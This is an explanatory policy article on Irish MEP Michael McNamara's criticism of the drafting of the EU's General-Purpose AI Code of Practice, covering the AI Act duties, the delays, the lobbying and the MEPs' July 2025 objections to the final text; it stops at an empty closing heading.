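# Michael McNamara's criticism of how the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI was drafted

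## What was the Code, and what power did McNamara have over it?

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary document that sets out how developers of large AI models can comply with the AI Act, the European Union's 2024 regulation on artificial intelligence. Thirteen independent experts wrote it, and the European Commission published it on 10 July 2025, almost ten weeks after the Act's deadline. Michael McNamara, an Irish member of the European Parliament (MEP), watched the drafting as co-chair of the Parliament's working group on the Act. He criticised the delay and the pressure on the drafters. In July 2025, he and four other MEPs objected to last-minute changes, and he endorsed the finished text a week later.

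The Code has a narrower legal effect than much of the debate about it suggests. McNamara's post let him follow the drafting closely but gave him no vote on the final text.

### What the AI Act requires of model providers

A general-purpose AI model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Gemini, can perform many different tasks, and other companies can build it into their own products. Its "provider" is the company or body that develops it and places it on the EU market. In its guidelines, the European Commission treats a model as general-purpose if it can generate language and its training took more than 10²³ floating-point operations, the arithmetic steps used to measure computing effort.

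The European Commission's *Article 53* gives the current wording of every provider's four duties. The provider must keep technical documentation on the model's training, testing and evaluation, and give it on request to national authorities or to the AI Office, the Commission department that enforces these rules. It must give businesses that build on the model enough information to understand what the model can and cannot do. It must also have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including a way to detect and respect rightsholders' opt-outs, and publish a summary of the content it used for training. Open-source providers are exempt from the first two duties unless their model carries systemic risk.

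"Systemic risk" is the Act's term for large-scale harm from the most capable or most widely used models, whether to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The Act presumes that a model has the relevant capabilities once its training passes 10²⁵ operations, a hundred times the general threshold. Providers of these models have four more duties under artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*. They must evaluate the model, including through adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make it misbehave), assess and mitigate the systemic risks, report serious incidents without undue delay, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattack.

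The Act sets out these duties in about a page. Article 55 requires providers to assess systemic risks but does not specify which ones, by what method, or whether an outsider must check the work. Article 53 requires a "sufficiently detailed" summary of training content but does not define how much detail is sufficient. The Act uses codes of practice to fill such gaps. Under artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 56*, the AI Office must encourage and facilitate codes that cover at least the duties in Articles 53 and 55, including the types of systemic risk and the procedures for managing them. The article set a deadline of 2 May 2025 and allowed the Commission to lay down common rules itself if no code was final by 2 August 2025 or if the AI Office found the code inadequate.

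Neither the Parliament nor the member states' governments had proposed codes of practice in their opening positions on the Act. Negotiators added them in the final talks, apparently because France, Germany and Italy had circulated an informal paper in November 2023 in which they preferred self-regulation through codes of conduct to "un-tested norms".

### What a signature is worth

The Code has three chapters. Transparency and Copyright are for all providers, while Safety and Security applies only to the few whose models carry systemic risk. The European Commission says in its questions and answers that the Code imposes no obligations of its own. The obligations come from the AI Act, which binds every provider whether or not it signs the Code.

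Signatories gain an accepted way to show that they comply. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ* on signing, the Commission will focus its enforcement on whether signatories keep to the Code. A provider that does not sign must demonstrate compliance by other adequate means and explain why they suffice, for instance with a "gap analysis" comparing its own measures with the Code's. It can also expect more requests for information and for access to its models. The Code's wording therefore has some effect on companies that do not sign, because they may still have to measure themselves against it.

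Providers can sign only some chapters of the Code, and signatories can withdraw at any time. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 full signatories, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral AI, and notes that Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta refused to sign any chapter.

The Act reserves the "presumption" of compliance for harmonised standards, which are technical specifications that the European standards bodies develop at the Commission's request, although McNamara and others have used the word loosely about the Code. Under artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 40*, a model that conforms to such a standard "shall be presumed to be in conformity" with the matching duties once the EU's Official Journal has published the standard's reference. The European Commission's *General FAQ* on standards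 explains that public authorities then have the burden of disproving conformity, and calls this benefit "unique to harmonised standards". A signatory of the Code has a recognised way to demonstrate compliance, but the burden of proof stays with the signatory. The law firm Crowell & Moring warned in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Published* that following the Code is not in itself conclusive evidence of compliance.

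The Act treats the Code as a stopgap that providers may rely on "until a harmonised standard is published". The standards now in preparation are for high-risk AI systems, such as those that need human oversight and risk management under other parts of the Act. They do not cover general-purpose models, so providers of those models cannot yet claim a presumption of conformity, and the Code is the best instrument available to them. This helps explain why people fought over its wording.

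### Who wrote it, who commented and who approved

The AI Office organised the drafting. It called for participants on 30 July 2024 and ran a consultation that drew almost 430 submissions. Thirteen chairs and vice-chairs wrote the text. The Office appointed them from the independent experts who put themselves forward.

Everyone else involved commented on the drafts. The European Commission's *The kick-off Plenary for the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) reports that nearly 1,000 people joined the online opening session on 30 September 2024. They came from model providers, companies that build on the models, industry, civil society and academia. They divided into four working groups, which were separate from McNamara's working group in the Parliament. One dealt with transparency and copyright, and the other three with systemic risk: how to assess it, how to reduce it by technical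 means, and how to reduce it through a company's governance. The plan was three rounds, each with a draft, meetings with the chairs and a period for written comments. The Commission's totals for the whole process vary. Its press release on publication day, *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025), gives over 1,000 stakeholders, while its questions and answers give over 1,400 participants, 1,600 written submissions and 40 workshops.

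Some participants had more access than others. Providers, as "the main addressees of the Code", also had their own workshops with the chairs, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* page of March 2025. The first took place on 23 October 2024, three weeks before the first draft. The law allowed for this kind of difference. Article 56 lets the AI Office invite providers and national authorities "to participate" in drawing up a code, whereas civil society, academia and other industry "may support the process". The chairs did not announce plans for additional workshops with civil society and downstream companies until the third draft.

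The schedule slipped repeatedly. At the opening session, the Commission expected a final text in April 2025. When it published the first draft on 14 November 2024, it expected the final text in May, according to *Commission publishes first draft of General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice* (2024). Participants had until 28 November to respond, and the chairs received 354 written submissions. They published a second draft on 19 December, three weeks after that deadline. In *Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2024), the European Commission promised a third for the week of 17 February, but it appeared on 11 March. It contained 2 commitments for all providers and a further 16 for those whose models carry systemic risk. In *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025), the Commission wrote that the final Code "should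 be ready in May". The legal due date of 2 May passed without a final Code, and the reasons for the delay became disputed.

The Code was published on 10 July 2025, which gave providers 23 days before their duties began on 2 August, instead of the three months originally planned. The lost time did less damage than it might have, because the Commission could not fine anyone under these rules until 2 August 2026, and models already on the market have until August 2027 to comply. The AI Office also promised to treat signatories as acting in good faith if they could not carry out every commitment immediately.

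The AI Office and the AI Board, on which each member state has one representative, were responsible for approving the Code, and on 1 August 2025 they published their assessment that it was adequate. Marcelin and Apraxine (2025) write in *The European Union's AI code of practice*, a briefing by the Parliament's research service, that the Commission could then give the Code general validity across the EU through an implementing act, which a committee of member-state experts could block. The Commission had not done so when the AI Omnibus, the 2026 law that amends the AI Act, removed that option. Under the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Commission now assesses codes itself, taking "utmost account" of the Board's opinion.

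National governments thus had a role in the procedure from the first draft to the last decision. Article 56 does not mention the Parliament, which had no role in the procedure even though it had passed the AI Act jointly with those governments.

### McNamara and the working group

McNamara won a seat in the European Parliament for Ireland South in June 2024 as an independent, and sits with the liberal Renew Europe group. He had represented Clare in the Irish parliament from 2011 to 2016 and from 2020 to 2024, and chaired its special committee on the response to COVID-19, according to *Michael McNamara*, a profile by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. In Brussels he joined the civil liberties committee (LIBE).

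McNamara arrived after the text of the AI Act was settled, so he had no part in negotiating it. The other co-chair, the Italian Social Democrat Brando Benifei, had been one of its two rapporteurs, the MEPs who lead the Parliament's work on a law. Kroet, in *MEPs Michael McNamara and Brando Benifei picked as European Parliament's AI overseers*, reported in October 2024 that McNamara had been appointed for LIBE and Benifei for the internal market committee, IMCO. On 14 October, Bertuzzi (2024), a reporter for the news service MLex, wrote that the former Belgian prime minister Sophie Wilmès was still the frontrunner for McNamara's post. Two days later Bertuzzi, in *Michael McNamara appointed co-chair of European Parliament's AI working group* (2024), reported that an internal Renew meeting had chosen McNamara, a first-term Irish member.

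The group's task is "monitoring and scrutinizing" how the Act takes effect, according to the committee page reproduced in Regulamento IA's *Working Group*. The Parliament had already set up similar groups for the Digital Services Act and the Digital Markets Act, two earlier laws on online platforms and large technology companies. MLex, quoted in CAIDP's *European Parliament Sets Up Working Group*, said those groups were meant to "maintain pressure on the European Commission". The AI group has fairly modest tools for doing so. It can invite officials and drafters to explain themselves, mostly in private, and its co-chairs report to the two committees in public. Its members, like all MEPs, can send the Commission written questions, which the Commission is expected to answer. They cannot amend, delay or reject a code.

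The group does hear from the people in charge. According to the European Parliament's page about the group, on 4 February 2026 the MEPs heard from Lucilla Sioli, the director of the AI Office, and the drafters of a separate code on labelling AI-generated content. A month later, Wiewiórowski (2026) addressed them in *Governance and Enforcement structure of the AI Act* as European Data Protection Supervisor, the authority that oversees the EU institutions' own use of AI.

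The general-purpose Code was among the group's first subjects. The group first met on 24 October 2024, and McNamara reported on that meeting to LIBE on 21 November, a week after the first draft came out. On 11 December the chairs and vice-chairs presented their work to the group. Benifei told IMCO the next day that certain measures "need to be clarified and strengthened", as Stieffatre reported in *MEPs make their first reports on code of good practice*. The group wanted a clearer method for identifying systemic risk. It also wanted the second draft, which was a week away, to oblige providers to have an independent expert assess their systemic risks and the measures against them.

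Benifei appeared before IMCO again on 17 February 2025, between the second and third drafts. Agence Europe's *Second version of AI Code of Practice struggles to align* reported that "serious concerns" remained about the transparency of training data and how far companies further down the supply chain could access it.

While the Code ran late, the group reported to committee about once a month. The Parliament's page lists reports on 27 January, 18 February, 17 March, 28 April and 19 May 2025, and another on the group's meetings of 30 April and 17 June. These are available as recordings, each credited only to "the Co-Chair", so the list alone does not show which reports McNamara gave. The criticisms of December and February were in Benifei's words, on behalf of the group, though McNamara may well have shared them. Only the November 2024 report from this stage carries McNamara's name, and the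 committee page records only that McNamara gave it and took questions from other members.

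## What did McNamara say about the delay and the pressure on the drafters?

Three public statements from the first half of 2025 are clearly McNamara's own: a conference speech in New Delhi in February, remarks at a policy retreat after the 2 May deadline had passed, and an *Irish Times* article on 24 June. The committee recordings do not separate his views from the group's. In all three statements he was unhappy with the Code's progress, but he was more ambivalent about whether to delay the AI Act's obligations until the Code was ready.

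### New Delhi, February 2025

McNamara spoke in New Delhi on 27 February, less than two weeks before the third draft came out. *Key challenge in AI regulation is balancing innovation with copyright protection* (Bose, 2025) reports that he described a "tug of war between AI providers and stakeholders" over the Code. He said the major technology companies all considered it strategic to take part, alongside a thousand other participants. He also complained that people mostly had only weeks to comment on a draft, and that one two-week window had fallen over Christmas.

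The complaint was fair, but Bose's paraphrase wrongly links the Christmas window to the first draft. The second draft arrived just before the holidays.

McNamara also raised copyright, which was his main theme by June. He said creators cannot find out which works a company used to train its model, so they cannot claim payment or even check whether their own work was used.

*EU's AI policy pivot due to overall sense of overregulation* (Mathew, 2025), an Indian newspaper report from the same day, paraphrases McNamara as saying that the EU acknowledges "a degree of overregulation" and that the Commission wants to simplify the AI Act. In that paraphrase he is describing the mood in Brussels, which does not necessarily mean he shared it. In the New Delhi speech he defended the Act as a way to encourage innovation and to build confidence among Europeans, who had been slow to use AI.

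The mood was evident earlier that month, when the Commission dropped the AI Liability Directive, a proposal to make it easier for consumers to sue over harm from AI products. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president in charge of technology, attributed the decision to competitiveness and cutting red tape, as Gülen (2025) reported in *Europe dials back AI rules and officials deny U.S. influence*. The EU denied that the Trump administration had influenced the decision.

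### A late Code and a postponed law

McNamara's next recorded remarks came at a retreat run by the IAPP and Harvard's Berkman Klein Center. The Code was now overdue, and Duball (2025) reported in *Navigate 2025* that he said publishing it before the rules for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August "looks ambitious now". He saw two reasons to expect a pause in the AI Act: US-led pressure over the burden of EU digital rules, and the Commission's delay in producing the documents companies needed to comply.

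McNamara complained that the Code was late, but he was prepared to accept a short pause in the Act itself because companies "need to know what it is they have to adhere to". Such a pause would have postponed legal obligations that were due to apply in August with or without a Code. "I think a delay is acceptable," he said, but a long one would deprive the regulation of "the momentum it needs to work". Duball does not report how many months McNamara thought would be too many.

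The IAPP has since interpreted the remark in two ways, and McNamara had said enough to justify either. In July 2025, it quoted the remark as an example of MEPs questioning whether a delay would benefit anyone in the long run. It later used the same quotation in *Irish MEP McNamara tapped AI Omnibus rapporteur* to illustrate his support for delaying parts of the law.

Poland also raised the idea of a pause, on quite different terms, at a meeting of EU ministers on 5 June. In *EU AI models rules should be delayed if code not ready*, Poland's deputy minister for digital affairs, Dariusz Standerski, told Bertuzzi (2025) that any pause should depend on whether the tools for complying were ready, and warned against one without conditions. "If we don't have the code, how should we introduce general-purpose AI," he asked. Because the obligations began in August and the Commission did not plan to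 propose amendments until the last quarter of the year, Standerski suggested an informal agreement that the Commission would not take member states to court in the meantime.

The Czech Republic asked for a delay of at least two years. A group of companies that included Airbus and the French model developer Mistral AI asked for the same, and also wanted the Commission to hold off enforcement until practical standards and guidance existed. McNamara's position was closer to Poland's than to theirs. He and Standerski both gave the missing Code as a reason to wait, and a two-year postponement sounds like the long delay that worried him.

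In early June Virkkunen told ministers that the Commission should not rule out postponing parts of the Act if the standards and guidance were not ready. But according to Bertuzzi, the Commission was discussing this internally only for the rules on high-risk systems, whose deadlines McNamara later worked on postponing. On 4 July a Commission spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, ruled out a delay, saying "there is no stop the clock, there is no grace period". He left open the possibility that the Code itself would not take effect until the end of 2025. The Code was published six days later, and the obligations began on schedule. McNamara had been too pessimistic about the Code and wrong to expect a pause for general-purpose models.

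### The Irish Times article

McNamara made his longest argument in *US pressure has complicated efforts to regulate AI*, in The Irish Times. He began with a speech by JD Vance, the US vice-president, at the AI Action Summit in Paris that February. Vance had warned that "excessive regulation" could kill the AI industry just as it was taking off. McNamara wrote that finalising the Code had since become "a slow-motion tug of war".

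McNamara's evidence that the Americans had affected the Code was thin. He wrote that "behind closed doors" some people in Brussels, whom he did not name, acknowledged that US pressure and nervousness in certain EU capitals had complicated the work. His example of the nervousness was Poland's call for a pause, which he described as a widely recognised warning sign that some governments feared moving too fast or setting off trade disputes they could not easily withstand. Two weeks earlier, Standerski had given Bertuzzi a more mundane reason, the missing compliance tools, and McNamara had said the same at the retreat. Both explanations may be right, since a minister worried about American tariffs would have had little reason to tell a reporter so.

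Most of the article is about copyright. Companies train their systems on the work of musicians, writers and journalists "without their consent, credit or compensation", McNamara wrote, and the systems can produce convincing imitations in seconds. The Commission answered that the AI Act could not go beyond the EU's 2019 copyright directive, which lets people use protected works for scientific research without permission. Creators replied that nobody had AI in mind in 2019. Many had hoped the AI Act would make developers account for their training data. As that hope faded, they heard promises of a broader copyright review the following year. McNamara expected the courts to decide until legislators acted, and he pointed to the *New York Times*'s case against OpenAI and a similar one by Indian publishers.

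This argument goes too far when McNamara writes that rights holders have no basis to ask for payment because they have no basis to object. It is unclear whether this was his own view or the Commission's. Either way, rights holders can opt out of the directive's other, broader exception for text and data mining, as the AI Act's copyright duty assumes. McNamara made a sounder practical point in New Delhi, that an opt-out is hard to enforce if creators cannot see what went into the model.

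McNamara discussed news publishers separately. The Reuters Institute's annual survey had just found that 7 per cent of people, and 15 per cent of those under 25, used chatbots to find news. Large publishers could sign licensing deals with AI companies, but smaller ones lacked the bargaining power, and he thought media pluralism would suffer as they lost revenue.

McNamara praised the Commission for its courage in proposing to regulate AI, but criticised the legislation for not settling how to balance European AI, trained on European data, against the protection of Europe's creative industries. The Code was supposed to help settle this, but it risked becoming "a fragile compromise text", under opposing pressure from Silicon Valley, which warned of overreach, and rights holders, who were already losing income. The Parliament, he wrote, "sits uneasily in the middle", inclined to defend a law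 it had just passed while citizens and creators asked it to fill the gaps.

For all its urgency, the article contains no proposed wording for the Code and no date by which McNamara wanted it finished.

### How much did Washington matter?

There is firmer evidence of American pressure than the anonymous remarks McNamara relied on. Kroet's *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice* reports that the US Mission to the EU wrote to the Commission in late April 2025 to object to the Code, and that a Commission spokesperson confirmed receiving the letter. Accounts of what the letter asked for differ. Stieffatre's *European Commission postpones publication of ‘General-Purpose AI Code of Practice’* reports that the Mission wanted the Code withdrawn. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access*, citing Bloomberg, reports that the Mission called the Code excessively burdensome and pushed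 for a pause in the AI Act.

The letter cannot explain the whole delay, because the third draft had already come out about three weeks late, in March. Vance's speech came before that draft, so earlier American pressure may have played some part. The drafters also faced heavy lobbying by technology companies and widespread criticism of the drafts from opposing sides, according to Stieffatre's report on the missed deadline. Many participants, and some MEPs, objected that measures to prevent violations of human rights and privacy had become voluntary. European digital industry associations objected to the "additional administrative burden". Several of the experts involved nonetheless thought that "some kind of common ground is in sight".

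With that much disagreement in Europe, the drafters might well have missed the 2 May deadline even without US pressure. McNamara's claim that this pressure had "complicated" the work is defensible, but the evidence does not support saying that it caused the delay.

### Who had access to the drafters

McNamara is not known to have cited the Mission's letter or the most detailed investigation of lobbying over the Code, which Corporate Europe Observatory and the German group LobbyControl published at the end of April 2025. Both organisations campaign against corporate lobbying, and they wrote the study to make that case. They interviewed insiders, some anonymously, and obtained confidential papers that Microsoft and Google had submitted to member states.

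They found that nearly 400 organisations had approval to take part, but only model providers could attend the dedicated workshops with the chairs. The reported invitation list included 15 US companies, almost half the total. The other 350 or so organisations could not attend, and sources told the campaigners that the promised minutes never reached them.

In the general meetings, participants submitted questions in advance through Slido, an online polling tool, and voted for their favourites. The AI Office normally considered the top ten. Participants could not unmute themselves or type comments, though they could react with emojis. Sometimes they had to apply for a speaking slot before they had seen the document under discussion. Nicole Pfister Fetz of the European Writers' Council asked for a full list of participants and did not get one, so she wrote down the names on her screen and looked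 them up afterwards to find allies. According to one participant, by the time civil society groups got their own workshop, the organisers said that only minor changes were still possible.

The study also compares what companies asked for with what changed. Google and Microsoft used identical wording to ask the drafters to move "large-scale, illegal discrimination" from the risks that providers must assess to the optional list, and the third draft did so. On copyright, a commitment to do due diligence on datasets obtained from others became one to "make reasonable efforts to obtain adequate information". The companies got much of what they wanted, but it is harder to say whether they got it because they asked, since none of the study's sources describes the chairs making a change for that reason.

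Regnier rejected the findings. He told Euronews that no one had received "structural favouring" and that everyone had been able to take part on equal terms and "through the same channels". The second claim is hard to reconcile with the Commission's own web page, which described separate workshops for providers. The AI Act would have given him a better defence, because it gives providers a larger role in drafting a code than it gives civil society. Jimmy Farrell of the think tank Pour Demain told the campaigners that the arrangement "could be seen as a compromise", because the Act had not required the Commission to include civil society at all. Google had complained to the Commission in January that other participants heavily outweighed the model developers, which was true by headcount.

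Only providers could sign the Code, and that mattered more than the number of participants. Nemitz and Oueslati (2025), in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*, argued that some people in the EU had come to measure the Code's success by how many large technology companies signed it, so each company could weaken the text by threatening not to sign. Paul Nemitz had recently retired as a director at the Commission, and Amin Oueslati worked on AI governance at The Future Society, a non-profit. Their example was Meta, which announced in February 2025, months before there was a final text, that it would not sign. The bargaining is even clearer in the campaigners' version, in which Meta's chief lobbyist said the company would not sign unless the Code changed significantly.

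Nemitz and Oueslati also wrote that a few US companies had already seen the latest version. They thought the Commission was underestimating the strength of its position, since it could adopt a stricter Code even if none of the companies signed. Their article is an opinion piece, but unlike McNamara's, it explains how pressure could have changed the text.

### The complaint about the consultants

In June 2025 the two campaign groups complained about another of their findings to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in the EU institutions. The AI Office had hired a consortium to support the drafting: the French consultancy Wavestone, the Italian consultancy Intellera and the Centre for European Policy Studies, a Brussels think tank. The complaint concerned Wavestone and Intellera, as Kroet reported in *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code*. Wavestone had been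 helping French companies adopt Microsoft's Copilot, and won a Microsoft "Partner of the Year" award in 2024. Intellera belongs to Accenture, which earns substantial revenue from selling generative AI services. The Commission's tender had excluded contractors whose conflicting interests might harm their work on the contract, and the campaigners argued that the Commission should have rejected both firms.

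How much these ties matter depends on what the consultants did. Insiders told the campaigners that the consultants mostly handled communications and prepared meetings, but also reviewed or summarised participants' written comments for the drafting. With some 1,600 written submissions, that work could be influential, although nobody has pointed to a slanted summary. Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management whom the campaigners consulted, said that such ties do not automatically amount to a conflict of interest. He considered the arrangement "not illegal" but possibly problematic from a democratic point of view. Wavestone would not say which tasks the consortium had carried out. In *GPAI Code of Conduct* (2025), the campaigners told Table.Media that the Commission had not answered their follow-up questions by the time they announced the complaint.

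The complaint appears to have had no published outcome, and the European Ombudsman's *Annual Report 2025* does not include it among the key cases. The Ombudsman opened an inquiry into a separate complaint, from Corporate Europe Observatory, about how the Commission oversees the writing of harmonised standards on AI. Another inquiry, in 2026, concerns the Code. According to the Ombudsman's *Ombudswoman asks Commission for clarity on guidelines assisting AI Act implementation*, an MEP whom the Ombudsman did not name had complained that the Code seems to excuse providers from some of the energy consumption records that the AI Act requires. Neither inquiry is about the consultants' contract.

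## What did McNamara and four other MEPs object to in the final draft?

Until June, McNamara had complained mostly about the delay and the pressure on the drafters. In July he joined four other MEPs in objecting to the text itself. Those four had already objected in March, when a draft of the Code appeared to make some of the most politically sensitive risks optional.

### The negotiators' letter of March 2025

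The third draft sorted systemic risks into two lists. Providers had to assess every risk on the first list, which included cyberattacks and loss of control over a model. The second list was "for potential consideration" and included risks to democratic processes and to fundamental rights such as non-discrimination. *Don't water down Europe's AI rules to please Trump, EU lawmakers warn* (Meyer, 2025) reports that both earlier drafts had treated large-scale discrimination as a systemic risk, and that the first draft had also named disinformation and the second had named large-scale manipulation, such as election interference.

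Several other duties depended on which list a risk was on. The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* required providers to set "risk tiers", including a level at which a risk becomes unacceptable, only for risks on the first list. Providers had to bring in outside assessors only for risks they had identified themselves, as civil society groups pointed out in a joint letter published by the digital rights organisation Center for Democracy & Technology (2025).

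On 25 March, eight of the people who had negotiated the AI Act wrote to Virkkunen. They included Benifei, Axel Voss, Sergey Lagodinsky and Kim van Sparrentak, four sitting MEPs who would return to the subject in July. Carme Artigas, who had represented the member states' governments during Spain's presidency of the Council, also signed. McNamara did not, because he had entered the Parliament after the negotiations ended. Svenja Hahn, who had followed the law for his group, Renew, did sign, so his absence is not evidence that he disagreed.

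A model comes under the Act's systemic-risk rules if it is very capable or if the Commission designates it because of its size and reach. Its provider must then assess and mitigate systemic risks, which the Act defines to cover harm to fundamental rights and society as well as to health and security. Citing this definition, the negotiators argued that once a model comes under the rules, its risks in all these areas count as significant, and nobody needs to filter them again by severity. They drew an analogy with the EU's Digital Services Act. In their view, the drafters had confused the test for selecting models with the list of risks to assess. They also argued that a code could not narrow what the legislature had agreed, citing rulings of the EU's Court of Justice that only the legislature may lay down the essential rules on a subject.

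This argument has a weak point because the negotiators' quotation omits part of the Act's definition, under which a systemic risk must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. A small, old model can also discriminate against job applicants, so a provider could argue that discrimination is not specific to the most capable models. The best reply is recital 110 of the Act, which gives harmful bias, discrimination and harm to privacy as examples of what these models might cause. The Center for Democracy & Technology's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) notes that the draft's compulsory list contained none of them. A recital only guides interpretation, but this one is hard to reconcile with making the whole category optional. The recital gives less support to the negotiators' further claim that risks in these categories need no additional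 test.

The negotiators also exaggerated when they called assessment of these risks "entirely voluntary". The third draft required providers to assess risks outside the first list that they could reasonably foresee and that were specific to the model's high-impact capabilities. The confusion was partly the drafters' fault, since the official summary of changes described the second list as risks that providers "may choose to assess and mitigate in the future".

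As a safeguard, the drafters had stated in the preamble to the third draft, as published by the European Commission, that a gap in the Code "does not absolve" providers from assessing and mitigating systemic risks. Providers therefore keep that legal duty, but because the Commission checks signatories against the Code, a risk missing from it could easily go unexamined.

Some of the negotiators met the AI Office's experts on the day of the letter, and Benifei told Meyer afterwards that "there is space for improvement". Marietje Schaake, a former MEP and one of the drafters, welcomed the negotiators' suggestions on wording. The Commission withheld its position until it had a final draft.

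### The questions of July 2025

On 9 July, the day before the code's publication, Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI Act code of practice draws 'great concern' from EU lawmakers* that a cross-party group of five MEPs had put written questions to the Commission about the final version. They were McNamara, Benifei, Voss, Lagodinsky and van Sparrentak. All but McNamara had signed the March letter.

The five MEPs objected to "the last-minute removal of key areas", such as public transparency, and to "the weakening of risk assessment and mitigation provisions". In *European Commission receives final version of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, Andrews reported on a letter with further complaints that Voss posted on LinkedIn. The group thought the Code narrowed the scope of the AI Act and created legal uncertainty. They asked how the Commission could think due process was safeguarded when it had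 not consulted the Parliament on such significant changes, while "most providers reportedly received the full text of the final draft".

The five MEPs made these complaints jointly, and the coverage does not show who drafted them or whether McNamara cared more about some than others. Neither the full wording of the questions nor a written answer from the Commission has been found, though both may be in the Parliament's register.

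### What changed between March and July

The MEPs objected to a pre-publication version of the Code, and they may have seen only a description of it. Writers' and human rights organisations had a similar worry. The European Writers' Council's *Code of Practice* describes a Commission presentation on changes to the Code that involved "the deletion of public transparency", and the organisations urged Virkkunen to restore that transparency.

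The published Code does have a measure on public transparency. The drafters may have put it back in the last few days before publication, or the presentation may have referred to the loss of a separate commitment on the subject, which became one measure within a broader commitment on documentation. The intermediate text would show which, but only the third draft and the published Code are available. They are four months apart, so a difference between them is not necessarily a last-minute change.

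Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) wrote the final text of the relevant chapter in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*. In the table, a "framework" is a company's general plan for managing systemic risk, and a "model report" applies that plan to one model.

| Subject | Third draft, March 2025 | Published Code, July 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| When to publish | Where necessary to assess and mitigate systemic risk | Essentially the same condition | Kept |
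| Framework | New and updated versions, with redactions | A summary, with removals | Narrowed |
| Model report | The report or a summary, including methods, results and mitigations | A summary with high-level results and mitigations | Narrowed |
| Reasons for releasing the model | Included in what the company publishes | Not mentioned in the publication measure | Removed |
| Models "similarly safe or safer" than an existing one | No special exemption from publication | No need to publish a model report | Exemption added |
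| Fixed list of risks that all must assess | Yes | Yes | Kept |
| Risks to fundamental rights and society | "For potential consideration" | Providers must consider them when identifying risks | Strengthened |

The MEPs were right that the public would get less information. Under the March draft, a company could satisfy the measure by publishing its redacted framework and a document explaining how it had tested the model and why it had decided to release it. Under the final Code, a company can publish a summary of the framework and a high-level account of the results and safeguards, and does not have to give its reasons for release.

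Trade secrets also gained protection. The March draft allowed companies to remove sensitive commercial information if the harm from disclosing it would be disproportionate to the benefit to society. The final measure lets companies remove such information to protect it, without requiring that comparison. The AI Office still receives the unredacted framework within five business days of the company confirming it, so the removals only affect what researchers, journalists and the public can read.

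However, the drafters had already made the most important cut to public transparency in March 2025. The second draft, from December 2024, had required companies to publish redacted frameworks and model reports, or an equivalent. In March the drafters added the condition that publication must be necessary for assessing and mitigating risk, which makes it easier for a company to publish nothing than any of the later changes do. They acknowledged that publishing such documents was "already a common practice in the industry" but said the change would align the Code better with the AI Act.

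The Code's choice of risks moved towards what the negotiators had asked for. Providers must now compile a list of possible risks based on all five areas in the Act's definition, including fundamental rights and society as a whole. The examples they must draw on include discrimination, privacy, freedom of expression and democratic processes. ALLAI (2025), a Dutch organisation, describes this process the same way in its analysis of the final Code. Benifei had signed the July questions, but he said in a statement quoted by Andrews that he and his colleagues had secured important provisions on fundamental rights.

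Still, the Code kept the filter that the March letter had rejected. After compiling the list, a provider decides whether each risk is systemic, meaning that it is specific to high-impact capabilities, has a significant effect on the EU market and can spread at scale. A company therefore has to consider discrimination but can conclude that its model poses no systemic risk of that kind, a choice it does not have for the risks on the fixed list. The complaint about narrowing the Act's scope still applied to the published Code, but much less strongly than to the March draft.

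The complaint about weaker assessment and mitigation is also partly right. The March draft required a company's framework to describe mitigations in as much detail as the science allowed, along with their foreseeable limitations and the conditions under which the company would stop developing or releasing a model. The corresponding list in the final Code requires a "high-level description" of the mitigations for each risk tier, although a separate measure still covers the decision to proceed. The March draft also required at least one detailed scenario of how each selected risk might come about. In the final Code, the number of scenarios and their level of detail must be "appropriate".

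The MEPs had grounds to say that the drafters had weakened particular provisions, but other requirements became stricter. Companies must keep records on serious incidents for five years, up from three in the March draft. The deadlines for first reports stayed largely the same, for example 15 days for serious harm to health, which now explicitly includes mental health.

### The Parliament's access and the companies' access

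The AI Act gave the Parliament no right to see or approve the final draft, so the Commission did not break any rule in Article 56 by excluding the Parliament. McNamara and his colleagues had a stronger argument that the exclusion was unfair, particularly if companies had received the draft.

MEPs had access earlier in the drafting process. The drafters came to McNamara's working group in December 2024, and the AI Office met the Act's negotiators in March. In their opening statement to the third draft, the chairs listed meetings with representatives of the Parliament among the "key features" of the process. The Commission had also said it would discuss a related document, the template for summarising training data, with the Parliament before adopting it, but it had made no similar promise about the final Code.

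The timetable on the European Commission's page of March 2025 did not include any comments on the final text. Written comments on the third draft closed on 30 March, and the next version was to go to a closing plenary and then be published. Civil society groups were in the same position as the MEPs. Any company that received the full final draft for comment therefore had an advantage not provided for in the timetable.

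Only weak evidence suggests that companies did receive it. Nine days before Bertuzzi's report, Nemitz and Oueslati had alleged that a few US companies had seen the latest version. The MEPs' claim was broader, covering most providers and the full text, but they qualified it with "reportedly". Neither group named a source.

Bertuzzi provided some indirect support when Jahangir interviewed him for *How the EU's Voluntary AI Code is Testing Industry and Regulators Alike* (2025). He said the Commission had proposed a grace period for signatories in private meetings with providers and acknowledged it only after press reports. This makes it more plausible that the Commission was also discussing the wording with them, but it does not show that anyone gave them the draft.

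Little is known about any workshops in early July where providers might have seen the final draft. The Commission's timetable lists a fourth round of provider workshops in the week of 24 March and none after that. No attendance list or minutes from a July workshop have been found. Such records could show whether the companies saw the full text, a summary or only the disputed parts.

It would have been reasonable to ask companies about particular measures, because the Act gives providers the larger role in drawing up a code and companies are well placed to notice a requirement they cannot carry out. It would be harder to justify giving them the whole text while MEPs and the other participants had to wait for publication, especially after the drafters had made changes that the MEPs considered significant.

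### The industry's objections and the drafters' defence

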